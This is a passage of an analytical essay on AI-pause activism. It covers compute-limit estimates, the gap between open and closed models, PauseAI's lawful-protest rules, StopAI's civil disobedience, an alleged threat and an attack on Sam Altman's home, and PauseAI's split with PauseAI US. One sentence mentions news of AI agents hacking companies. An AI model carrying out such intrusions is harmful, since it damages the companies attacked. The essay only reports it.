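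Estimates for a lasting limit on compute are even rougher. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that a strictly enforced limit would slow AI only by a factor of two to four, because developers would keep finding more efficient methods. On that guess, a ten-year pause would still allow two and a half to five years' worth of progress.

Researchers could get better evidence by taking a model whose parameters have not changed since 2024, giving it the newest tools and much more computation, and measuring how its best results change from year to year. If the gains levelled off quickly, deployed models could safely stay in use for longer. Continued large gains would strengthen the case for restricting how people use them, and perhaps for withdrawing them.

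### Could governments withdraw the models?

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match it on a common scale of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

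Other estimates of the gap are a little larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. If governments withdrew every closed model tomorrow, users could therefore switch to open models about as good as the best public ones of last summer or early autumn.

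Governments could still make open-weight models much less widely used by forbidding companies to host them. This would work best against ordinary users, but it wouldn't stop a determined group, which is who governments would most want to stop. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit in the memory of 14 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 such chips outside a monitored facility.

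The gap also means that a government that found a danger in a new closed model would have perhaps three months to act before anyone could download a model about as capable, or about six months in cybersecurity. A training pause would help if it covered open-weight developers, because they could not then train a model to match the closed one. But Mozilla reports that Washington recently debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

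Nobody seems to know how many copies of the leading open-weight models run outside the large hosting companies. An order to a few cloud providers would stop most use of these models if nearly all of it passes through them. But if thousands of groups already run private copies, anyone willing to break the law could still use the models even after a worldwide withdrawal.

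## Lawful protest and the break with StopAI

No government has adopted PauseAI's treaty. PauseAI is trying to change that through lobbying, public education and lawful protest. It rules out violence and civil disobedience, which is deliberate, nonviolent law-breaking.

### The rules for protesters

Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest accepts its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, a list of eight pledges. The nonviolence pledge covers verbal and physical aggression, and gives the practical reason that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". Protesters also promise to obey local, regional and national laws, and to follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. Under another pledge, "Action over doom", they agree to talk about solutions.

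A second set of rules, PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, applies to all its events and online forums. It tells members to "Critique ideas, not people" and bans threats and name-calling. Penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban.

The pledge to obey the law goes further than the pledge of nonviolence. Someone who sits in an office doorway and refuses to move hurts nobody but is usually breaking the law. PauseAI doesn't say much about why it rules out nonviolent lawbreaking. One likely reason is that it worries about appearances. People often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so it tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy".

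### Does peaceful protest work?

In its FAQ, PauseAI argues that protests show the public that members care enough to give up their time, and that protests can change opinion, votes, company behaviour and policy. It adds that most people support peaceful protest, and that there is no evidence that protests backfire unless they turn violent.

Some good research supports the part about violence. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets, to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and found that they probably moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. But many famous nonviolent protests of that period, such as sit-ins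 at segregated lunch counters, broke the law, so the study is weak evidence on whether lawful protest works better than civil disobedience.

PauseAI's claim about backfire is too strong. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people learned about protests of varying severity. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. Blocking a highway is disruptive but not violent, so the results are some evidence that nonviolent protest can backfire too. The experiments measured immediate reactions, which may differ from the effect of a long campaign.

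This finding actually helps PauseAI. If only violence backfired, it would have little tactical reason to forbid civil disobedience.

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is probably the closest precedent for a pause. In *Go Mobilize?* (2023), Charlie Harrison looked to it for lessons. Campaigners in the late 1990s turned much of the public against GM food, supermarkets dropped it, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Earlier approvals largely stayed in force, and farmers in Spain kept growing GM maize. This looked a lot like PauseAI's proposal to pause new frontier training without withdrawing deployed models.

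The European campaign against GM food is weaker evidence for lawful protest. Some campaigners destroyed field trials, and the effect of that is hard to separate from the effect of marches and petitions. The mad cow disease crisis had also recently damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators. And shoppers gave up almost nothing by avoiding GM food, whereas many people like using AI.

### How many people come

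*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people, Joseph Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By May 2024 the protests had spread to thirteen countries, according to *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024).

In late February 2026 protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI put the turnout at 300, while a PauseAI announcement gives "around 500" and calls the march the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety. Neither figure comes with a counting method. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes several organisations taking part, with concerns ranging from safety to labour and art, so the lower figure might leave out some of the other groups'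 supporters, though this is only a guess.

Reports of the London march on 21 November 2026 also differ on attendance. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives around 1,000 people, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports "hundreds" marching that weekend. Both could be right if the true number was somewhat below 1,000. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds more through central London, according to Mills.

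Protest may not be the main cause of this steady growth. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller said that everything had "completely changed" in a week. The three years of small protests may have mattered mainly because they left an organisation for those people to join.

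### How StopAI began and what became of it

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, refused. "I kicked them out," she told Fortune (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). In an online comment, Elmore also said the reason was that they wanted to do "illegal things and disruptive stunts", and complained that they had then more or less stolen the name.

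The two men founded StopAI in 2024, and the group concentrated on OpenAI in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Some of what StopAI did was legal. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters that September. In November, someone working for the protesters' legal defence walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena to appear at their trial. Members were also hostile to people who share many of their fears. One got on stage at a conference of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, and called one of the speakers, who had a role in overseeing Anthropic, a murderer.

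Later that November, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI offices and "murder people". StopAI said in a statement that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

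In early December 2025 Reichstadter was back in jail, accused of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. StopAI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

PauseAI's links to StopAI seem to have ended early. Transformer notes that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, but PauseAI US says it has not worked with StopAI since the group was founded. Both statements can be true if the protest took place before the founding.

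Kirchner's alleged threats are poor evidence against civil disobedience in general. Reichstadter's blockade was very different from what Kirchner allegedly planned, and StopAI's other members reported the threat to the police. The episode does show that a small group can lose control of a member, but lawful groups face that danger too.

### The case for breaking the law

The argument from urgency is that if AI might kill everyone within a few years, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is useless, and trespassing on company property is a trivial wrong by comparison. PauseAI can't easily dismiss this, because its own FAQ says that people should act as if they had very little time left. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, also thinks the window for slowing AI down is probably short, but wants more money and volunteers for grassroots groups and doesn't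 call for law-breaking.

A related argument is that people who say a company may kill their children, but only hold up a sign outside its office, may not seem to believe what they say. Going to jail would make their belief harder to doubt.

Urgency is a reason to use whatever tactics work fastest, so if blockades lose a movement support, having little time is a reason to avoid them. Someone who accepts that the emergency excuses trespass also needs a further principle to explain why it doesn't excuse violence, and StopAI's leaders say they have one. One online critic of PauseAI compares blockading an AI company today to staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. The critic thinks even ordinary climate-style tactics are premature, because scientists don't agree about AI the way they agree about the climate.

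The better argument for civil disobedience is that a radical wing can make moderates more acceptable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments, published as *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates then looked less radical. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

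There is some evidence from a real campaign too. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after, and reported in 2024 that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This is a correlation, so something else might explain part of it.

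PauseAI US hopes to have a similar effect. It expects most of its influence to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies people take seriously, so that more moderate safety measures become possible. It tries to do this with a bold demand and lawful tactics, but the experiments are more encouraging for StopAI, which uses radical tactics.

StopAI can only help PauseAI in this way if the public can tell them apart, and their similar names make that difficult. The full headline of Goldman's article described them together as "anti-AI groups facing questions" after an attack that neither had helped organise. PauseAI should keep its distance even if the radical wing helps, because endorsing StopAI would weaken the contrast between them and so gain PauseAI nothing.

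### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. PauseAI and StopAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

However, the suspect had been on PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord. In December 2025, he posted there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none containing an explicit call to violence. Moderators found one message ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events.

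PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them.

His contact with StopAI was briefer. He joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. StopAI says he received "a firm 'yes'" and stopped posting, several months before the attack.

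By these accounts he was a marginal figure in both groups. Thirty-four messages in two years is about one every three weeks. But people usually read much more than they post, so we can't judge from the low count how much PauseAI's community influenced him. The organisations giving these accounts also have an obvious interest in playing down the connection.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks such groups share the responsibility. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but she told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone.

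Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, answers that people too easily conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. In his view, it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of protest groups. He cites the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after their concerns were ignored. He thinks dismissing AI protesters could make violence more likely.

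PauseAI argues in its own defence that, without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, also wants to "give people something other than violence to do".

Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano could both be right, since warnings of extinction might frighten a few people into violence while organised protest gives many more a peaceful outlet. A single attack can't show which effect is larger. Much also depends on whether the warnings are true. PauseAI's FAQ compares AI to a plane whose engineers see a 14% chance of a crash, which is bound to alarm some readers. Keeping quiet about that estimate would be hard to defend if it is reasonable, but if it is wildly exaggerated, PauseAI is frightening people for nothing. Either way, PauseAI can reduce the risk of violence by keeping moderators alert and offering people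 something useful to do, which is roughly what its "Action over doom" pledge is for.

### PauseAI's rift with PauseAI US

PauseAI next broke with the leadership of PauseAI US, an organisation that obeys the law. Around the end of August 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". He approved of pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which he described as "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence".

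That stretches the word a long way. Harsh words about an AI researcher are neither violence nor civil disobedience, and Elmore expelled StopAI's founders for wanting to break the law. Several people who otherwise disagree with Elmore found the reasoning absurd. They argued that judging character is one of the main ways people decide whom to trust, and that a movement worried about reckless companies can hardly avoid it.

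*Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* gives a better explanation. PauseAI wants citizens, politicians and the industry to talk to one another, and many of its own staff and volunteers used to work in that industry. It also says it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help the cause.

Elmore sees the situation as an emergency and argues that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore. She has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and that there is no "right" way to deliver this criticism because the people who object to it are doing wrong. She also argues that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that calling people out brings in donations and volunteers.

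PauseAI US could test Elmore's last claim against its own records, but an increase in recruits wouldn't settle the dispute, because her critics worry about the people who stay away. One supporter of PauseAI UK said they had hesitated to join because Elmore's approach had seemed to represent the whole movement. Others fear that she alienates safety researchers inside AI companies, who might otherwise give campaigners evidence to show politicians.

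The argument became sharpest over Elmore's call for AI developers to face something like the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Some critics heard a threat of state violence, because those tribunals punished people for crimes that no law had clearly defined beforehand and sentenced some of them to death. Defenders replied that societies hold trials so that people don't take revenge themselves. Demanding prosecution is lawful, and the defenders are right that it differs from calling for an attack on anyone. It still seems an unwise tactic, because engineers who expect to be prosecuted have less reason to help bring about a pause.

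The split leaves two organisations with nearly the same name and the same rule against breaking the law. One volunteer who thought PauseAI US was part of PauseAI had applied to start a local chapter with it, and was still waiting for an answer when the disendorsement arrived.
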